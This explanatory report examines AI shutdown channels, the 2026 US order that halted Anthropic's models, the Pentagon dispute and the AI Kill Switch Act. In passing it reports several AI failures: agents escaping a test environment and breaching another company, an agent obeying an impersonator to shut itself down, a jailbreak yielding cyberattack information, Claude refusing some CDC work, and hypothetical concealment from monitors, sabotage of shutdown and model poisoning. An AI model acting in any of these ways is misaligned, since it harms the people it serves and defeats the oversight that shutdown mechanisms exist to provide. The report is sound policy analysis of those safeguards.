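# One government shutdown channel or many independent kill switches for AI systems: who controls them, who guards them and how they can be attacked

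## What a shutdown channel is, and three ways to have more than one

A kill switch, or emergency shutdown system, quickly halts a process that seems to be doing harm. Refineries and chemical plants rely on these systems to stop a process when conditions become hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) applies the term to artificial intelligence and reviews where in the technology such a switch could be placed.

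In July 2026 two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to shut down their systems. In September the governor of California, who wants a kill switch for the most capable models, issued an executive order calling for an expert panel on new safety measures, as Chen reported in *California governor wants to implement a kill switch for frontier AI models* (2026). People still disagree about who should hold the switch. One design gives a single public authority both the legal power and the technical means to stop an AI system. Another leaves the means of stopping it with the many firms a running system depends on: its developer, cloud operators, chip makers, the businesses that deploy it and electricity utilities.

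A trained AI model is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights. Servers in a data centre run the model to produce outputs, which engineers call inference, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do the same. An AI agent is a model joined to a program that lets it act through accounts, tools and other software. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous machinery, stresses the importance of that program. A model asked to send an email only produces a request, and no email is sent until the program that holds the email account carries out the request. Somebody can therefore halt a running system at several places, called control points, including the model's servers, a tool connection, the chips and the power supply.

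Halting one machine is easy. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, says in Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* that locally "you literally unplug a cable". He thinks a global shutdown would be almost impossible.

### The four steps of a channel

A shutdown channel is the whole path from a decision to stop a system to proof that it has stopped. It has four steps. First, somebody with the legal or contractual authority to do so decides that the system must halt or do less, and issues a stop order. Second, the order reaches whoever or whatever can act on it. Third, a mechanism at a control point executes the order, for instance by revoking a password or shutting down a server. Fourth, somebody confirms that the system has stopped. A report that the mechanism worked is not enough, because an agent's program can start up again on another server, and instructions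 it has already sent may still go through.

On an escalator, one rider can do all of this by seeing a trapped passenger, pressing the red button and watching the escalator stop. With an AI system, different parties commonly handle different stages, and one of them may be software. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI has since said that it is working towards "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Under such procedures, a program would both decide on a shutdown and carry it out. Alternatively, a regulator can decide and a company can carry out the decision. Perez favours a version of this in which the law would require the firms in control of each site to keep a working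 means of shutdown, and a public agency could order them to use it in an emergency. Either the firm that carried out the order or an inspector with independent access can confirm that the shutdown worked.

The question "one or many?" therefore applies to each step separately. A single authority may command a thousand switches, or every passenger in a station may have the right to press the same one. A law that names who may decide leaves open how the order is transmitted, executed and confirmed. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University study of cutting power to data centres, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) find that current American proposals concentrate on who should decide and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. According to Perez, an authority that wanted to command every control point would have to maintain a line of communication to each one, work out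 the order in which to halt them and verify that each had halted.

### Missed stops and false stops

A missed stop is a needed stop that does not happen, comes too late or halts only part of the system. A false stop is one that should not have happened, whether caused by an error, a misuse of authority or an attacker's forged command. Engineers who design automatic shutdowns for industrial plants measure both. Vatn's university lecture notes on reliability, *TPK4120* (2022), define the "probability of failure on demand" as the chance that the shutdown system cannot do its job at a given moment, and the "spurious trip rate" as how many times per hour it activates without a real need.

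Perez shows that even an escalator's stop button is prone to both missed stops and false ones. Making the button more conspicuous reduces missed stops but increases false ones. On 27 February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked button, until a transit employee stopped the machine. The man died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, somebody used the stop within about two minutes. Washington's transit authority had once left its escalator buttons unpublicised because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after a rider whose clothing had caught in an escalator died of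 strangulation.

The harm a false stop causes depends on what relies on the system. Designers aim for a safe state, in which neither the halted system nor anything that depends on it does further harm, but switching a system off does not always produce one. If an AI system helps a hospital triage patients or a bank authorise payments, stopping it without a backup harms the people waiting.

There is far more evidence about failures to stop AI systems than about needless stops. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories independently classify some 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring mostly lacked the legal authority for one, while cases involving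 physical harm or AI agents mostly lacked the technical means. The 80% figure doesn't estimate how often shutdown channels fail, because stops that work in time leave little harm to report and so rarely appear in the database, and because in some incidents no stop was feasible. Needless stops are also unlikely to be recorded in a database of harms. They can be neglected in process engineering too. The international standard IEC 61511 requires designers to specify a spurious trip rate, which measures how often a safety system shuts a process down needlessly, but *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) describes safety engineers as often preoccupied with failures on demand and unfamiliar with the spurious trip rate.

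An attacker may want a stop to fail when it is needed or to happen when it isn't. Someone using an AI system to break into computer networks wants the stop to fail. A blackmailer or a hostile state may want a bank's system to halt, and forging a stop order could be easier than breaking into the system. Perez cites a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges at the request of a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. A channel's attack surface, meaning all the points at which an attacker could trigger, block or take over the channel, includes all four steps. An attacker can mislead the person deciding, forge or jam the message, disable or seize the switch, or fake the confirmation.

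Designers can trade missed stops against false stops by choosing what a system does when it receives no signal. Most machines run until told to stop. A stop-by-default system halts unless somebody keeps renewing its permission to run. Mark Nitzberg, of the University of California, Berkeley, described to Hall a chip that would need a message every minute "from the authorities" and would stop working without it. A cut cable would cause a false stop in this design, instead of the missed stop it would cause in an ordinary one.

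### Any-one, quorum and partial

People who call for many switches may mean any of three arrangements. In an any-one arrangement, each of several switches can stop the whole system on its own. In a quorum arrangement, a set number of key holders must agree to stop the system or, in a stop-by-default design, to keep it running. With partial controls, each switch stops only its own part of the system.

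Spreading the power to stop an AI system among developers, cloud operators and deployers mostly yields partial controls. Perez observes that each can stop some of an agent's activity but none can stop all of it. Companies' current efforts also rely on partial controls. Axios reports that firms are experimenting with layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and cut off the resources they need, because strong AI systems run across many machines with "no single plug to pull". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an AI-driven process may cross organisational boundaries, or that other people and systems may already have acted on its outputs. Switching off the original system would then help but would not end the process.

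A small calculation shows how much the arrangements differ. Suppose there are three switches, each with a probability p of 5% of failing when needed and a probability q of 1% of causing a false stop over some fixed period. Both numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the switches fail independently.

| Arrangement | Missed stop | False stop |
|---|---|---|
| One switch | p = 5% | q = 1% |
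| Any one of three | p³ = 0.0125% | 1 − (1 − q)³ = 2.97% |
| Two of three | 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 0.725% | 3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.03% |
| All three required | 1 − (1 − p)³ = 14.3% | q³ = 0.0001% |
| Partial controls | some part keeps running: 1 − (1 − p)³ = 14.3% | some part halts needlessly: 1 − (1 − q)³ = 2.97% |

The same reasoning applies to any number of switches. If a stop requires k of n switches to agree, it fails when at least n − k + 1 switches fail. The probability of a failed stop is the sum of C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from n − k + 1 to n, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j switches out of n. A false stop needs at least k false signals, so its probability is the sum of C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ for j from k to n.

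With any-one switches, missed stops are 400 times rarer than with a single switch, but false stops are nearly three times as common. Requiring unanimity makes false stops rarer and missed stops more common. Two-of-three reduces both. Partial controls tie for the worst figure in each column, because a complete stop needs every switch to work and a false signal from any of them halts something. Their errors are smaller, though, because an incomplete stop may still limit the damage and a false one halts only part of the system. The chance that all three switches fail and everything keeps running is still just 0.0125%.

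Industrial designers face the same trade-off. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS* (2018), an engineering consultancy's guide, starts from a single device with a 3.3% chance of failing when the plant needs it. Adding a second device, when either can trigger the shutdown, cuts that to 0.14% but doubles the rate of false trips. If both devices must agree, the chance of failure rises to 6.6%, but false trips become about 1,500 times rarer than with the single device. Two-of-three voting, in which any two of three devices can trigger the shutdown, has a 0.43% chance of failure and makes false trips about 500 times rarer than with the single device. It is the most complex and costly of these arrangements, but Kenexis says it is very popular where a plant needs high safety and cannot tolerate frequent false trips.

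In practice, a figure like 5% would depend heavily on how often engineers test the switch. In Vatn's simplest model, a switch breaks unnoticed at a rate λ and engineers test it at intervals of τ, so its average probability of failure is about λτ/2. A switch that breaks once in ten years on average and is tested every year has a failure probability of roughly 5%, and testing it twice a year would halve that. If engineers test all three any-one switches on the same day, the 0.0125% roughly doubles, because each switch is most likely to be broken just before its next test, and all three reach that point together. A single fault or attack that disables several switches at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure, could remove far more of the gain from having extra switches.

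Attacks matter as well as chance failures, because an attacker chooses which switches to target. With three switches, an attacker who wants to force a false stop must control one switch if any one can trigger a stop, two if the rule is two-of-three, and all three if the rule is unanimity. To block a needed stop, the attacker must disable three, two or one respectively. The two numbers always add up to four, or to n + 1 with n switches. Requiring consent from one more key holder therefore makes a false stop harder to force and a needed stop easier to block, by one switch each. The only way to improve both is to add switches that the attacker cannot reach by the same route.

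### The opening case for each side

One argument for a single channel is that everyone knows whom to call, and whom to blame if a stop comes too late or should never have happened. A single authority can also act quickly, without waiting for a developer, a cloud operator and a utility to agree, and it has less reason to hesitate than they do. Vermeer told Hall that "the incentives are just not aligned" for a company to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) argues that it may be crucial for authorities to be able to shut systems down rapidly, for instance by closing a data centre where a rogue AI is running or where attackers are using AI for a large cyberattack. Coordination matters most when each available switch stops only part of a system, because somebody then has to direct the use of all of them, perhaps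 in a particular order, to achieve a complete stop. A single channel also lets a government concentrate the money and expertise for security that dozens of firms would otherwise spread over dozens of channels of uneven quality. Perez warns that distributing the authority to stop gives attackers more people to impersonate.

Advocates of many switches object to concentrating control in one channel. If the only channel has a broken link or a faulty program, or its officials cannot be persuaded in time, there is no other way to stop the system. Anyone who steals its credentials, or any official who abuses them, can halt everything the channel reaches. *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner op-ed by lawyers and technologists against the AI Kill Switch Act, raises this worry and argues that mandatory switches would bring new dangers to critical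 infrastructure. The objection also applies to switches in private hands, but a switch that controls one firm's system puts less at risk than a channel that controls every firm's. Separate switches also let the people nearest to the trouble act on what they can see. In July 2026 Hugging Face detected and stopped an intrusion into its systems without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. During those four days, a central authority that had to identify the system before ordering a halt would not have known where to send the order.

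## Two disputes over who can switch off Anthropic's models

In June, a month before that intrusion, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to cut off access to two of its AI models. The government knew exactly where to send the order, and Anthropic withdrew both models from every user within hours. In March, another part of the same government had declared Anthropic's influence over its own models a danger to the armed forces because officials feared the company would switch them off.

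### The order of 12 June 2026

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic the letter on a Friday at 5:21 pm Washington time. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the company had to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest and most powerful models, "by any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. It later said the authorities had not told it their specific concerns.

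The government did not publish its legal basis either. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the department most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technical knowledge as well as physical goods. They treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can also immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter, without the public consultation that a new regulation needs. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis at least plausible, even though he had filed a brief for Anthropic in its separate case against the Pentagon.

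How plausibly the export rules applied depends on what the department was controlling. Model weights fit the rules best, because they are themselves a technology. But Anthropic's customers used the models over the internet, and the weights never left the company's servers. A control on the weights alone would have affected only employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents, and Anthropic might have needed some of them to fix the fault. Dangerous outputs fit less well. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include tools for cyberattacks, so a model's instructions for an attack arguably qualify.

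Remote use of a model is the hardest case to call an export. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software online, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the department would have had to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous outputs.

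### The evidence behind the order

The case against those safeguards came from Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) compiles accounts from several news outlets. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that the company's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. The researchers had used a series of prompts to obtain information about cyberattacks that the model should have withheld. It is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model.

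Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the same jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

Officials then held several calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat. White House officials told Politico that they had spent hours asking Anthropic to work with them and imposed the controls as a last resort. Both accounts could be true if the 90 minutes came at the end of those hours. It is unclear from either account how much of the evidence Anthropic saw before the deadline.

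David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, publicly gave the government's version. He said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said a tester had found a narrow bypass, which brought up a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said the government had known of these before Fable 5's release, and that they were present in other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

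Much of this disagreement is about facts that a neutral laboratory could check by running the same prompts on Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block a model found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks", with protections against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

An administration official told Axios that no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos, which would explain why the controls applied only to Anthropic. That claim is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's comparison to GPT-5.5, though a model could be far more capable overall and still reveal nothing new through one jailbreak. Sacks denied any link to the Pentagon dispute, but Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, weakened that denial by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right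 to throw Anthropic out.

### How well the channel worked

The government issued the legal order, and Anthropic quickly carried it out itself. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request and then obeyed an order, which supports the argument that a company won't withdraw its best product unless somebody can compel it. But this shutdown channel depended on the developer complying and running the models itself. If Anthropic had published the weights, people abroad could have kept running their own copies despite the letter.

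The order fit the problem poorly. The alleged fault was that certain prompts drew out information useful for cyberattacks, but the letter restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to follow the letter exactly, an American using the same prompts would have kept access. Because it could not, millions of harmless uses stopped along with any dangerous ones. A narrower shutdown might have blocked only the relevant kinds of request, but whether Anthropic's filters could do that was the point in dispute.

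The officials' decision was the step most open to attack. As far as the public record shows, they relied on one company's demonstration and judged it against no published standard. Someone who wanted a rival's model taken offline could show officials a sufficiently frightening demonstration instead of breaking into the rival's servers. Nothing suggests that Amazon had such a motive, and as an investor and supplier it stood to lose from a shutdown. A channel that acts on a private report within a day needs a way to tell whether the report is dishonest or mistaken.

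Customers could see that the service had gone, but not whether foreign employees still had access inside the company, which the order also forbade. Neither Rozenshtein nor Nolan describes an outside check on compliance.

Restoring access to the models took 18 days. Senior technical staff from Anthropic flew to Washington on the first weekend. In the week ending Friday 26 June, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, the administration let the company restore Mythos 5 to a select group of government-approved organisations. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on the evening of Tuesday 30 June, and customers regained access on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

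The conditions Anthropic had to meet in return are not public. Axios found it unclear what technical or policy changes the company had made, particularly to keep foreign nationals out, which had been the order's only requirement. Anthropic may have repaired a serious fault, or the government may have decided that the fault had never justified the ban. Without knowing which, outsiders cannot tell whether the 18-day stop that began on 12 June was needed.

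Rozenshtein called the order "a standardless export letter" and argued that Congress must set the standards and procedure if the federal government intends to switch frontier models on and off. The AI Kill Switch Act followed in July.

### Who lost access, and the argument abroad

The shutdown affected far more people than those the jailbreak concerned. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable 5 before it was switched off. In reporting the remark, Nolan does not say what the hospitals used it for or whether any patients were harmed. There is little evidence so far of how severe the disruption was.

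Network defenders had a particular stake in the Mythos models. The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in the Pentagon dispute, says Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April to use its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It also cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos. Any defenders who had moved to Mythos 5 by June lost it on the same evening as any attackers, and had to wait for government approval or for the controls to end. It is unknown how many defenders had moved to it, or whether the gap left any software unrepaired.

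Politicians abroad worried more about where the switch was than about what it had interrupted. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and the internet and said that others can unplug infrastructure that they control. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency in 2027, called the order a "wake-up call". In Britain, the former security minister Tom Tugendhat said it showed that sovereignty was now more about "code than cannons", and complained that British regulation had put safety ahead of building a competitive industry.

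They propose "sovereign AI", in which each country controls the models, computing infrastructure and data it relies on. This would protect French or British hospitals from a false stop ordered in Washington. It would also create powerful models that an American stop order could not reach, so several governments would have to agree to halt a dangerous capability everywhere. The June order may have brought that situation closer. Ben Murphy, of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called it "another step on the balkanization of technology".

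Murphy also warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. That would weaken the shutdown channel, because officials would know less about a model's faults when making a decision. Meanwhile, the government's informal influence was growing. In late June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers at the government's request. Axios described the result as an ad hoc regulatory environment. A recent executive order had given the administration until August to produce standard tests of new models' security risks.

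### The Pentagon's fear of its supplier

The earlier dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Department of War, as the administration calls the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic for a contract clause permitting "all lawful uses" of Claude. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the department had been running a dedicated version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms since March 2025. In response to the request, Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions in its terms of use but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

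Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and set a deadline of 5 pm on the 27th. If Anthropic did not agree by then, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from defence work. Or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what the nation needs. Judge Rita Lin, who later heard Anthropic's case in California, remarked that the two threats fit together poorly, since the first implies that the company is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential to it.

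Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The government has since conceded that it had no legal basis for that order.

Emil Michael, the under secretary then negotiating the contract, set out the department's reasoning in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" its model or change the model's behaviour during a military operation. He argued that the company was seeking "an operational veto" by insisting on its restrictions.

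Michael pointed to an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court link the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about "whether they would cause their software to stop working", as quoted in the news site Bot Mutiny's account of the later appeal, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Amodei had told the department before the designation that the company did not object to that use, and Lin noted that Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

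The department feared a false stop, ordered by a private company in the middle of a battle. That is a reasonable worry for an army, and the courts gathered a good deal of evidence on whether it was technically possible.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

Once Anthropic had handed a model over to the department or its main contractor, it could not "access, alter, or shut down" it. The Northern District of California treats this as undisputed. The deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot see what the department's staff type into it. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that check for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. The monitor in Claude Gov cannot intervene and only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. The ban on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance was only a written rule, because the company had no technical means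 of enforcing it.

To change how Claude behaves on those systems, Anthropic has to train and supply a replacement model. Cloud providers and the department test the replacement before it goes into operational use, and Anthropic neither runs nor supervises the tests.

Most of this comes from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector business, who is not a neutral witness. But the government offered nothing to rebut it and used his description of the testing in its own argument. The government's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. A week later his second declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. In later filings the government said that real-time access was not the department's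 "true concern". For litigation, this is unusually clear evidence that there was no remote kill switch.

Anthropic did keep some influence over future versions. It can openly train a model to refuse certain tasks. Such refusals affected government work in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The company could in theory also hide something harmful in an update, which the government called "model poisoning". The department's own tests guard against that, and Lin found nothing in its records to explain why they would not be enough. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other AI model whose inner workings its users cannot inspect.

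In June, Anthropic was able to withdraw Fable 5 worldwide in an evening because the model ran on servers the company controlled. It had no such power over the military's systems. If the Commerce Department had told it to halt a copy of Claude Gov there, Anthropic could only have passed the request on to the Pentagon. A law requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would not, by itself, put a working switch on a system that someone else runs.

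The agencies that used Claude could switch off their access quickly, as events in late February showed. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for other agencies, immediately suspended all Anthropic models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access, and the Department of Homeland Security's leadership ordered firewall blocks.

The Department of War, which had called the risk unacceptable, gave itself 180 days to remove the products. Hegseth expected Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. An agency can block a website by changing a firewall, but it needs months to replace a model that military work depends on. On 2 March, three days after the president's order to stop using Anthropic's products, the Department of Health and Human Services told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

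### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had based the designation on two separate laws, which sent Anthropic to two different courts. They reached opposite results.

In California, Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. The law before her defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this definition as aimed at covert acts and hacking, and held that a supplier does not become an adversary by arguing openly over contract terms.

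She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Her evidence included an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the formal designation, saying "we are very close here" on a new contract. The ruling leaves the department free to stop buying from Anthropic. Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the government in the other case, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that the ruling gives too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

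The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, decided the second case on 25 September by two votes to one. That case involved a broader statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation to "deny" or disrupt its function.

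Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, interpreted "manipulate" as skilfully arranging or controlling something, even without a bad motive. He concluded that training Claude to refuse certain tasks met this definition. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its opinions, which contradicts Lin's reading of the same events.

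The absence of a kill switch made little difference to this reasoning. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas had already proposed at the May hearing to "forget about the concern about the kill switch in real time", because the department would still have an unpredictable model. When Anthropic argued that it had no back door, the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour with each new version and that the department cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber".

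This is a fair description of how armed forces depend on suppliers. A model that nobody can shut off remotely still falls behind if its maker stops improving it or improves it in ways the customer dislikes. But that slower kind of control is very different from a shutdown in mid-operation, because the department can see it coming, test for it and hire another supplier.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the other verbs in the definition, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant the law to cover deliberate and deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of agreed restrictions. She warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a commentary from a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court,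 predicts uncertainty for every technology company that sells to the military.

Under the majority's reading, a developer that builds limits into its model, or keeps a way to withdraw it, can now lose defence contracts for doing so, whatever its reasons. This matters for any plan to spread the means of stopping AI among private firms. The department also has a legitimate interest, because a spy or a hacker inside the supplier could misuse any control the supplier keeps. Neither court had to decide how a supplier might keep an emergency stop that both sides could trust.

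Court review took much longer than the designation itself. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the measure while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. The court did not rule until nearly seven months after the designation.

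On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force until the court acts.

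## The AI Kill Switch Act: one federal authority over switches kept by developers

The June order probably rested on export law, which Congress did not write for stopping AI models. On 23 July 2026, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives that would create a power for that purpose. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide when a model has to stop, and the companies that run the models would keep the switches. The secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the federal body that helps defend civilian networks.

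### Who would have to keep a switch

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices. A company must keep a switch if it runs such a system, or a product built on one, as an online service for others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems for purely personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

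Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, thinks this covers the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them, but not an ordinary business that uses software with ChatGPT built in. On that reading, a cloud company that resells another firm's model could need its own switch if it earns enough from the model, but one that only rents out servers would not.

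The revenue test may exempt the newest models, which are the ones that worry people most. The bill's wording leaves unclear whether the $500 million must come from the particular model or can come from all of a company's large models together. If it must come from the particular model, a model released this year would be exempt for at least its first months, because it earned nothing last year. Counting the company's large models together would avoid this problem.

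A smaller problem with the cost test is that it uses current prices, so an unchanged model could drop out of coverage when cloud computing gets cheaper.

The agency could fix both, since it would have to revise the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* objects that this gives the agency far too much discretion, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous a rogue agent is. The second objection is right, although using those measures does keep the duty off small firms.

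### What the switch would have to do

A covered company would need the technical ability to stop the model's inference, to cut off users' access to it, to suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use, and to shut the model down. The bill does not define "shut down", so it is unclear what the last ability adds to the other three. The list does not mention training.

Suspending a pattern of use is the most precise of these tools, the narrower kind of stop that was missing in June. It also has the lowest threshold, because the company or the secretary may single out an account that risks breaking the law or the product's terms of service. Much of that conduct would be far from catastrophic. However, the secretary could order a suspension only after one of the serious incidents described below.

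The bill also lists milder measures for a credible risk of such an incident. A company could slow the model's inference, limit its computing power, disable one capability, suspend the model, or move whatever depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. Moving to a backup is the only measure meant to leave the people who rely on the model in a safe state.

The sponsors' press release, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes the bill as establishing this graduated response. The bill itself only requires the secretary to consider such a framework, along with the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, when writing the rules. The secretary could therefore consider backups and still not require any.

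### When the secretary could use it

The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct by a system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
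- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires any harm, so the secretary could often act before anyone was hurt. That also raises the risk of false stops. Loss of control includes a system behaving "contrary to the instruction" of its developer or operator in a high-stakes context, and a model that ignores one line of its instructions in a hospital arguably qualifies. The main restraint is that the secretary's order must be proportionate to the incident.

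In other respects the trigger is narrow. The government can give orders only after an incident has happened, and the bill mentions credible risk only in its passage on graduated measures. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, described the bill more broadly when he praised it for letting the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

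The bill excludes incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing". (Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which prompted the bill, began inside one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model that the company had not released. CyberScoop makes the same criticism. The government could argue that the breach still counts, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. It is unclear whether "other structured testing" must also take place in a controlled environment.

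The bill doesn't fit the June order well either. Amazon's researchers were also testing, and a jailbreak involves people misusing a model, which is hard to describe as the model pursuing its own goal. If a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, as the government suspected, the testing exemption would not apply, but the secretary would still have to classify a model's obedience to a malicious user as a loss of control. Lieu's office says the bill addresses the problems behind both events, but as drafted it might not have authorised an order in either case.

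The secretary also has to find out about an incident, and a company would have 15 days to report one after becoming aware of it. Moran's separate AI Incident Reporting Act would allow seven, according to *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), an opinion piece on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. OpenAI took four days to trace the July intrusion to its own agents. A company that took as long could wait another ten days and still report on time. In a fast-moving attack, the secretary would have to rely on the victims, the press or the company's goodwill to find out sooner.

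### From the order to the proof

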